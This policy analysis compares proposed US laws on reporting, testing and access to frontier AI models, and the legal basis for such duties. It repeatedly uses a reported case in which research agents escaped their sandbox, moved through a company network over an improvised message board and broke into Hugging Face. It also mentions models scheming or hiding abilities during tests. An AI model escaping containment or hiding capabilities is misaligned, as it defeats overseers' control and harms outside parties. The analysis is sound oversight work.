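The meaning of "loss of control" would also have determined when OpenAI had to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet from their sandbox in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but staff decided not to stop the test. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the July dates:

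| What OpenAI learned | Date | Report due if this started the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Agents had reached the internet | Late May | Within three days |
| Agents were moving through its network | 27 June | 30 June |
| Agents had attacked the software tool through which they escaped | 19 July | 22 July |
| Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July |

On either of the last two dates, Commerce might have received the confidential report after OpenAI's public announcement. The bill would have given officials an early warning only if a sandbox escape counted as loss of control and OpenAI's staff recognized it as such. Because the reporting deadline depends on what a company learns, LawAI wants California to pair its reporting rule with a duty to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers, but not smaller ones, to explain in their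 frameworks how they identify incidents.

The 24-hour rule would not have applied, because nothing suggests that the intrusion put anyone's life at imminent risk.

#### The same case under the other two bills

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act fits the intrusion best. It covers attempts to circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorized access to systems, so nobody would have to prove that OpenAI had lost control. The bill excludes behavior that a company elicits solely through a test designed to elicit it, unless the behavior indicates what the model would do in real use. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, but the agents attacked a real company. The late-May escape could also have qualified, in which case officials would have received a report by early June. All this assumes that Commerce had already designated the models.

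The Kill Switch Act is a worse fit, although its sponsors cited the intrusion when they introduced it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode took place during structured testing. Homeland Security could reply that red-teaming requires "a controlled environment", which the agents had left, but the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. The bill is also aimed at technology that a company makes available to outsiders, which may exclude the research model.

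### Risks from internal use

OpenAI never intended to release the research model, and only a small number of its staff used it. The FRONTIER Act's public transparency reports would not have covered it, because they are due when a model is released. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first users of their own most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. If companies use those models to speed up their research, their progress could get further ahead of what the government knows.

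The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months. A developer could propose another "reasonable schedule" in writing, which would take effect if the Under Secretary agreed. The bill sets no maximum interval, so the two could agree on one report a year.

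Arnold and Llerena note that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has argued that regular reports save time compared with reports tied to a release, and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch.

The bill is weak because it does not specify what a company must assess. LawAI criticizes California's similar requirement because a developer can limit what officials learn by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. A company that ran no tests of its internal agents could truthfully report that it had found no evidence of danger. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by including particular tests in the minimum requirements for frameworks. LawAI also wants developers to update California within 24 hours when a risk rises well above the level they last reported. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for internal-use summaries, so a risk that emerged just after one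 summary could go unreported for three months unless it led to an incident.

If OpenAI had been sending summaries at the end of each quarter, its June summary could have mentioned, about two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that agents had reached the internet in late May. But OpenAI would have had to see that escape as a sign of catastrophic risk, and its staff had just decided that the June alert was not serious enough to stop the test.

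### Assessments by licensed organizations

Each very large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its framework and other safeguards are good enough, including for internal use. Officials would then not have to rely only on the developer's judgment.

Under this standard, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. For example, a model with a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $200 billion disaster has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. It would pass easily if it brought benefits of $20 billion a year but fail if it brought only $1 billion, even though the danger is the same in both cases.

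Some comparison of this kind is hard to avoid, because a zero-risk standard would rule out every powerful model. But two competent IVOs could easily disagree about the result. The bill does not explain how to weigh deaths against money, or whether it matters that a company's customers get the benefits while strangers bear the risk. Estimates of rare disasters are also very uncertain. If the chance in this example were 15 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected loss would be $30 billion and the more valuable model would fail too.

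#### Licensing and access

An applicant for a license submits a plan that describes its tests, its methods for recommending corrections, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. To grant the license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on the decision.

An IVO loses its license if it departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if its methods become obsolete. It also loses the license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to record their doubts, though it may also encourage long reports that list every conceivable problem. The threat of losing the license matters more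 because the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where willful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury.

A developer must give its IVO timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems that the assessment reasonably requires. The developer can impose security and confidentiality rules if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and other business information. The IVO's report must describe any important limits on its access, so officials would know if a company had withheld anything.

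The first assessments could take a long time. Developers have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client, but the bill sets no date for that first license. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first such license followed on 1 January 2028, developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire an IVO, and some might not receive a report until mid-2029.

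#### From the report to the filing

The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. If it delivers a report on 1 March, the procedure runs as follows:

1. **1 March:** The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously. It describes any weaknesses and recommends corrections.
2. **By 15 March:** The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
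3. **By 22 March:** The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. It has seven days from receiving the reply, so this date comes sooner if the developer answers early.
4. **By 31 March:** The developer files a post-assessment report with the Under Secretary that includes its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion.

Officials receive the IVO's report at the same time as the developer, so the developer cannot press for changes to the final version before officials see it. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, but it does not have to publish its reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply. Readers might therefore learn that the IVO had recommended better protection for model weights, but not that it considered the developer's response inadequate.

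The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident. An IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, that its recommended corrections would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told officials in a post-assessment report is inaccurate or misleading. The developer then has seven days to respond to the IVO, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion. The developer must file its response and the opinion with the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report.

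The duty to publish covers regular assessment reports but not supplemental ones. Suppose the IVO's report of 1 March is favorable, and on 17 April the IVO tells the company and the Under Secretary that the finding no longer holds. The next regular report might not be due until 1 September, and the company would have until 1 October to publish it. For more than five months, the company could leave the favorable report on its website without disclosing that the IVO had withdrawn the finding. The sponsors could prevent this by requiring companies to publish supplemental reports too, with the same redactions.

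## Bills that would give the government access to models and weights

Under the FRONTIER Act, private assessors would examine the largest developers' models, and officials would read the assessors' reports. Other members of Congress want federal testers to examine the models directly. Two Senate bills go furthest and would let officials obtain the weights. Senators Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) wrote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), and Senator Mark Warner (D-VA) wrote the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061). Congress has passed neither bill, and several of the newer House proposals exist only as outlines.

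### What testers can learn from each form of access

The simplest form of access is through an interface. The model runs on the developer's machines, and testers send it requests over a network and read its answers, much as customers do. If the developer also offers a version without safeguards, testers can measure both scores in the earlier example, where the model broke into 3 of 50 practice machines with its safeguards on and 31 with them off. But testers must trust that the developer has connected them to the version it plans to release. The developer may also be able to read their requests, which is a problem if a question about nuclear weapons is itself classified.

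A score obtained through an interface shows only the minimum a model can do. The model might have failed on the other 19 machines because the testers gave it poor instructions, or because it was hiding an ability. Testers could check by training a copy of the model further and testing it again, but customers usually cannot do this with a developer's most powerful model.

Under supervised access, testers work on the developer's premises and the weights stay there. If the developer agrees, they can examine the model's internal calculations while it answers, compare several versions of it and train a copy. If they train the copy for two days on records of successful break-ins and it then gets into 42 machines, that result is a better estimate of what a thief could do with the weights than the score of 31. The developer still controls how many chips the testers can use, which tools they can bring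 and how long they can stay.

An agency that receives the weights can run classified tests on its own machines without the developer watching. It can also retest the same model months later, for instance when somebody discovers a new jailbreak. However, it also needs the software that runs the model and enough chips to hold the weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each would fill ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model would take more memory. The agency would also have to guard its copy, and a collection of several companies' weights would attract spies.

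| | Interface | Supervised access | Delivery of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Developer's machines | Developer's machines | Government's machines |
| Testing the safeguards customers will have | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer also supplies the safeguards |
| Examining the model's internal calculations | Rarely | If the developer agrees | Yes |
| Training a copy further | Rarely | If the developer agrees | Yes |
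| Keeping classified tests from the developer | Difficult | Difficult | Yes |
| Retesting later | While the developer keeps the model available | By appointment | At any time |

The safeguards need separate attention because some of them are not in the weights. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5, for example, work alongside the main model. An agency that received only the main model's weights could measure what a thief could do with them but not judge how well the commercial product resists misuse.

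The amount of testing matters too. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, testers who run 1,000 sessions have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. They need about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance. Testers with their own copy of the model can run that many if they have enough chips, but the developer may limit how many requests testers can make through an interface.

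In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that China is stealing weights from American AI companies, which would in a sense give it more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has. The comparison is right about the kind of access, since a thief with the weights can train and alter a model freely, while federal testers can do only what the developer has agreed to.

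### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. Two years earlier they had published a framework under which an independent federal body would have licensed the developers of the most advanced models. In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a federal office to review frontier models for extreme risks, but their bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. S. 2938 would postpone the question of licensing until the Energy Department had tested models and recommended permanent rules to Congress.

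#### Models and developers covered

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers any AI system trained using more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution goes through the same steps as a bill, so changing the threshold would be as hard as passing a new law.

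This would stop a Secretary from quietly exempting a favored company, but it would also make the program slow to adapt. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* was 81 public models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, about twice the number of evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026. Many of those models would by then be well behind the frontier, and the Secretary could not drop them without Congress. The Secretary also could not add a dangerous model whose developer had used 5 × 10^25 operations.

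The bill has no revenue or spending test. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use. A two-person company that substantially modified another developer's open-weight model would therefore have the same duties as OpenAI if the original had passed the threshold.

The bill also applies to a company once it takes steps to start a training run, so the Energy Department could ask questions before the model existed. It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that a company intends only for its own use, such as OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face intrusion, because the definition refers to systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

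#### Materials the Secretary could demand

Developers would have to take part in the testing program and supply the materials and information it needs when the Secretary asks. The bill lists what a request may include:

- the system's underlying code;
- the data the developer used to train it;
- its weights or other adjustable parameters;
- the "interface engine or other implementation", a phrase the sponsors do not define but which probably means the software through which people use the model;
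- detailed information about its training, architecture (the arrangement of its parts) or other aspects.

With the weights and the software, the department could run the model itself. By searching the training data, testers might discover that a developer had trained its model on the questions they planned to ask. Such a model could score well on a safety test without being safe. The delivery would be large, since 17 trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, take up 68 terabytes, or 34 times as much as a trillion weights.

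The Secretary may request anything on the list but does not have to request all of it. The program could therefore range from testing some models through an interface, without obtaining their weights, to collecting every listed item from every developer. The only limit is that the materials must be "necessary to carry out the program". The bill does not set security standards for the department's copies, expressly exempt them from public-records requests or say when officials must delete them. By contrast, BIS promised confidentiality for the much less sensitive reports it sought in 2024.

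#### The bar on deployment

A developer may not deploy its system until it has met these duties. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access to the system, including by selling the model to a single bank or publishing its weights. The fine for failing to participate, withholding materials or deploying in violation of the ban is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

The bill requires developers to participate in the program and deliver whatever the Secretary requests. It does not set a date before release by which they must come forward, or expressly require the department to finish testing before release. The department could argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are complete, while the developer could argue that it has complied once it has answered every request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier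 AI* describes developers as having to submit their models for testing before they can put them on the market, which is stricter than the text but was probably the sponsors' aim.

The bill also does not require a model to pass the department's tests. If the department found that a model helped its testers design a nerve agent, it would give the developer a formal report of the risks, but the developer could still release the model as long as it had cooperated. In this respect S. 2938 is much weaker than a licensing system, though it would give officials far more information than the FRONTIER Act would.

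The bar on deployment could also take effect before the program opens. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the bar would apply immediately, but the department would have until 30 May to set up the program. A developer that wanted to release a model in April could not take part if the program had not opened. A court would probably not punish the developer for failing to take part, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by delaying the bar until the program opened.

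#### The tests and the plan for Congress

The department would run standardized, classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers, and their jailbreaks would have to match or exceed those expected in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations, presumably meaning that the evaluators would not know whose model they are testing.

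The incidents include threats to critical infrastructure, use of a model as a weapon by a foreign adversary, loss of control, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. They also include a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which is hard to test for in a laboratory. Testers can find out whether a model can hack by trying it on fifty practice machines, but no similar experiment shows how it would affect the job market.

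S. 2938 defines loss of control very broadly, to include any case in which a system deviates from rules set by its designers or operators. A chatbot that ignored an instruction to answer in French would technically qualify. This breadth does less harm than it would in the FRONTIER Act, where a loss of control triggers a report, because here the definition guides the department's testing. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* calls the erosion of civil liberties a "reportable" risk, but the bill has no separate duty to report incidents.

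Within 360 days of enactment the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and then update it at least once a year until the program ended. The plan would:

- summarize the test results and the trends in what models can do;
- recommend standards, certification, licensing requirements and a structure for oversight;
- outline continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing;
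- suggest a new office, a new agency or more money, if the work needs them;
- evaluate whether the models tested could escape human oversight or approach artificial superintelligence, which the sponsors define partly as AI that matches or exceeds people across most domains.

The department would also develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The bill itself would not authorize the government to take over a company or its models.

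If the bill were enacted on 1 March 2027, the first plan would be due on 24 February 2028. If the department took its full 90 days to open the program, it would have about nine months to test models and write the plan. The first plan would therefore probably be based on tests of only a few models.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the fines, and considers it certain to develop into active regulation. That goes too far, since Congress would have to pass another law before anyone needed a license. But a department that had spent a year testing models with an instruction to recommend licensing rules would be well placed to argue for them. The commentary also points out that the bill provides no new funding, which is a more immediate problem because red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers are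 expensive and AI companies compete for the same people.

The bill has two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Tennessee Republican. LegisLetter lists no action on it since the day it was introduced, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

### Warner's proposals for testing before release

Warner introduced S. 5061 on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill had no cosponsors, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*. Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and his bill would have the NSA do the testing.

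The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a company to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce, including access to the weights and the "configuration files, runtimes, or software libraries" needed to operate the model. PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, describes this as a duty to provide the NSA with the weights. That seems the natural reading, since the NSA would hardly need the supporting software if the model stayed on the company's machines. But the bill requires the company to "make available" access, so a company might argue that it could comply on its own premises.

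The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs very well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It sets no compute threshold. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in NIST would develop technical evaluations to determine which abilities count. Five federal bodies, including the NSA and the Treasury, would choose some of its members, and the Secretary of Commerce would add outside experts. Some of those experts would work for AI developers, though they could not vote on matters that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers.

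The Board need not hold its first meeting until 120 days after enactment, and the bill sets no deadline for its evaluations. But the duty to give the NSA access would begin at enactment. For the first months, companies would have to decide for themselves whether their models were dangerous enough to qualify, and those that wanted to avoid the review would have a reason to decide that they were not.

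Warner would also open testing to people outside government. The NSA would run a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure, and the firms that supply their computer systems, could test how a new model affected those systems before the model was released. A power company, for example, could find out whether the model could break into its control software and fix any flaws before criminals could use the model. Qualified independent experts could take part on subsidized terms, with limits on publishing classified or proprietary information. The 21 days would leave little time for this, especially if the NSA wanted to finish its own tests first.

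The NSA would then give the developer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. A company that failed to give access on time would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938. A $100,000 daily fine would be roughly 2 percent of revenue for a company just above the FRONTIER Act's highest revenue threshold, $5 billion over 36 months, or about $4.6 million a day.

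Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. Suppose a company released a model on 1 October without telling the NSA, and received notice on 20 October. It would apparently avoid any fine by complying on 27 October, after almost four weeks of sales. A company that had published its weights would be much worse off, because it could not withdraw copies that others had already downloaded.

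Warner's bill has an easily fixed drafting error. It directs the NSA to use the computing resources provided under section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Trump had rescinded 18 months earlier.

A bill from Senate Democrats, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would allow a longer review by creating an AI Safety Board and giving its reviewers access to a model 45 days before release. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner sought unanimous consent for the bill on 29 September. A single objection defeats such a request, and Warner's office said that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate did not vote, so the episode does not show how many senators support the bill. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing for it.

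### House proposals of autumn 2026

The American AI Security Act, sponsored by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the NSA's findings more force. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill, introduced on 10 November, would direct the Commerce Department to write rules for a compulsory review. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

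The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be deployed because an understaffed NSA didn't finish its review in time.

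For a model that a company hopes to release on 15 October 2028, the bills would work out as follows:

| | S. 2938 | S. 5061 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agency | Energy Department | NSA | NSA |
| Access to weights | If the Secretary requests them | Yes, with the software needed to run the model | MeriTalk mentions access to the model but not weights |
| When access must begin | When the Secretary requests it | By 24 September | By 15 September, or 16 August to allow for an extension |
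| Effect of a bad result | A report to the developer | Voluntary guidance | The developer must generally carry out the recommendations first |

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The point about clearances is strong for nuclear and biological weapons, where a tester may need classified knowledge to recognize a dangerous answer, but weaker for ordinary software flaws, which private specialists routinely find.

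Anthropic has proposed relying on private evaluators instead. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that the company has shared with members of Congress. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. Private evaluators could start sooner than a new federal program, but their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for relying "entirely" on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors they select. That is an overstatement, because CAISI also tests models, but outsiders get little benefit from results they cannot see.

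On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The sponsors' announcement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) gives little detail about evaluations. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check their work. This could mean either federal testers with a copy of the weights or a private auditor reading the company's files. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

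Two other House Democrats have early-stage plans for testing AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Pramila Jayapal of Washington released a framework on 1 October that would make AI companies obtain a federal charter. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to prove its safety in an isolated government testing facility and win federal approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Hers is the strictest of these proposals because it requires proof of safety, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal would let a developer release a model that had done badly in its tests.

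### The Senate talks

Cruz was meanwhile negotiating his own bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week.

Congressional aides and a lobbyist described the ideas under discussion to Reuters the next day. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators were aiming to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

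On 14 September, Reuters reported two more powers that the Secretary of Commerce would have. The Secretary could ask a developer for evidence that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

The two powers would work best together. A company asked for evidence would naturally choose its most reassuring tests, and auditors could then check them by running their own. But without a regular report or a fixed date before release, the Secretary might not know when to ask, and might learn about a dangerous model only after customers had it. The accounts also don't specify what the auditors could examine. If they used only the customer interface, they could test the safeguards thoroughly but would learn much less about what a thief could do with the weights.

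Klobuchar said she wanted developers to work with government experts to "verify and test" their models. Cruz described a narrower aim of addressing catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". An agreement limited to those threats might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved hacking and loss of control.

The talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He was "frustrated by that". The negotiators do not appear to have published a text since then, so it is unclear which of the September ideas they agreed on or dropped.

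A testing bill would need Republican votes even in the new Congress. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and as many as 290 House members, so 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House would have to join all the Democrats.

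## What law each reporting duty rests on

If Congress passes none of these bills, a President who wants to compel reports from frontier developers will need authority from an existing law or the Constitution, because an executive order cannot create that authority. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis of Biden's 2023 order by the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes the Congressional Research Service for this rule. The CAISI testing agreements and the White House accord do not need such authority, because companies were free to refuse them.

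The 2023 order opens with a general reference to the Constitution and laws of the United States. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) but did not cite a particular section of the Act. The Congressional Research Service thought Biden was most likely using Title VII, a collection of miscellaneous powers. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo, narrows this down to section 705.

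### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 appears in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The argument that it allowed Biden's reporting duty runs as follows:

1. The President may obtain information and require reports from "any person", by regulation, subpoena or otherwise.
2. The information must be necessary or appropriate, "in his discretion", for administering the Act. Since 2003 the section has expressly included information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.
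3. Frontier developers are part of that industry. The Act's definition of national defense covers military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, all of which AI models can affect.
4. An earlier President had delegated this power to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603.
5. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of their inquiry and make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. In 2023 no agency appears to have had such data on frontier models.

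Critics mostly attack the link to national defense. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that Congress meant the Act to secure goods the country might run short of. Truman used it to expand industry during the Korean War and Trump to get ventilators made during the pandemic, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra thinks Biden wanted the information mainly to prepare future regulation.

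The sentence that Congress added in 2003 answers much of this, because it does not require a shortage. Officials can study an industry's capabilities before they know whether it needs help or protection. Mehra also relies on passages about bias, labeling and jobs from the order's general statements of purpose. The dangers listed for the reporting duty itself were weapons, hacking and loss of human control, which are much closer to national defense. LawAI's memo calls the objection that the DPA concerns production and not restriction "legally dubious". Section 4.2 did not restrict anyone's production in any case. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, points out that the Act contains many powers, some potentially broad.

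The supporters' case is weaker on how long the reports would continue. Earlier surveys under section 705 covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas Biden wanted ongoing reports. LawAI calls this unusual, and an article in the national-security law publication Lawfare argues that using Title VII to govern frontier models goes against the marginal role it was meant to have. Section 705 doesn't limit how often the President can ask for information, but a court might doubt that a "study" can continue indefinitely.

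Opponents could also cite President George H. W. Bush, who said when Congress renewed the Act in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans who own and work in businesses. His remark has no legal force, and Congress did not limit the sentence on industry studies to wartime when it added it in 2003. The Commerce Department had also used section 705 in peacetime, to survey the American AI industry in 1994.

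The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine is a more serious obstacle for broad uses of old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court told judges to hesitate before finding that Congress had given an agency a power of great economic or political significance. Mehra argues that the reporting duty could qualify because of its compliance costs, the delays it might cause and the political dispute over AI. She gives no dollar figure. Even ten times the work that BIS estimated would occupy about 25 full-time employees across the industry. That is a small burden by the doctrine's standards, although a court could give more weight to the political dispute.

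Mehra accepts that courts often defer to Presidents on national security. But that deference has limits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a different emergency statute did not let Trump impose tariffs. Mehra also accepts that a narrower order could be lawful if it had a clear connection to defense and addressed specific threats. Her example is an order requiring developers to disclose security vulnerabilities that foreign adversaries might exploit. Biden's questions about hacking ability and how model weights were protected would fit that description well. The January 2024 survey therefore seems to have had a sound legal basis, at least for those questions, while the basis for the open-ended quarterly reports seems less certain. LawAI knew of no lawsuit when it published its memo, and Trump rescinded the order six months later, which left companies little reason to sue.

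The section's wording could support broader demands than Biden made. It lets the President inspect a company's "premises or property" as well as its records. A future administration might argue that this allows officials to examine a model on the developer's machines. A developer could answer that testing a model for weeks is different from inspecting property.

A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the more serious threats are prison for the people responsible and contempt of court if they defy a judge's order. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day for most reporting violations.

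Congress must also renew the DPA periodically. According to another Lawfare article, the most recent extension ran through September 2026. Section 705 lets the President keep using the section's powers for two years after the Act lapses. But the Code refers to a separate clause that terminates the section itself, so a company could challenge a demand that officials made after a lapse.

The same article considers Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use the DPA against Anthropic. He was probably relying on Title I, which lets the President make companies prioritize defense contracts. Biden's order makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. Some demands under the Act could still be unlawful, and demanding work from a company is a much larger step than demanding information.

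### Other powers to demand information

The most useful alternative is section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission order companies to file reports on their business and practices even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about AI investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it asked seven companies about companion chatbots.

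The FTC could ask for safety tests, particularly where a company had advertised its model as safe. But because the commission's work is consumer protection and competition, it would have a harder time justifying a question about whether a model helps to grow a virus if the company had made no public claim about that. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand for reports and set a lenient test. The agency must have authority over the subject, and its request must be reasonably relevant and not too indefinite. The commission generally cannot publish the trade secrets it receives, and it needs clearance from the White House budget office to send the same questions to ten or more companies.

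Other powers produce information only as a by-product:

- **Export controls.** A company that needs a license must describe what it wants to export. LawAI notes that the controls generally do not apply to published software, so they are of little use for models whose weights anyone can download.
- **Emergency economic powers.** Biden used these for his proposed rules on the foreign customers of cloud companies. They require a threat that comes largely from abroad, which makes them a poor basis for questions about an American developer's own tests.
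- **Contracts and grants.** The government can ask for test results before it buys a model or funds research. A developer that does not want the money can decline.

Another part of the DPA, section 708, could help voluntary schemes. It gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they carry out an agreement sponsored by the President. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to meet and set common standards, which competitors are normally cautious about doing because of antitrust law. They would have to bring their agreement under section 708 to get this defense, and joining would still be voluntary.

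LawAI's short answer was that existing powers could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. They are much more likely to support a single round of questions, since both section 705 and the FTC's power are available in principle.

### Constitutional limits on a new statute

Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce directly, so a reporting statute would not need a link to national defense. The FRONTIER Act repeats the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" throughout its definitions, presumably to show that it rests on this power. Companies could still challenge the reporting duties under the Bill of Rights.

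#### Compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish a report compels it to speak. The Supreme Court is fairly tolerant of this in commercial matters. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require that such ads disclose those costs. It held that a state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

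The Court limited the lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The majority refused to apply the test because the notices concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject.

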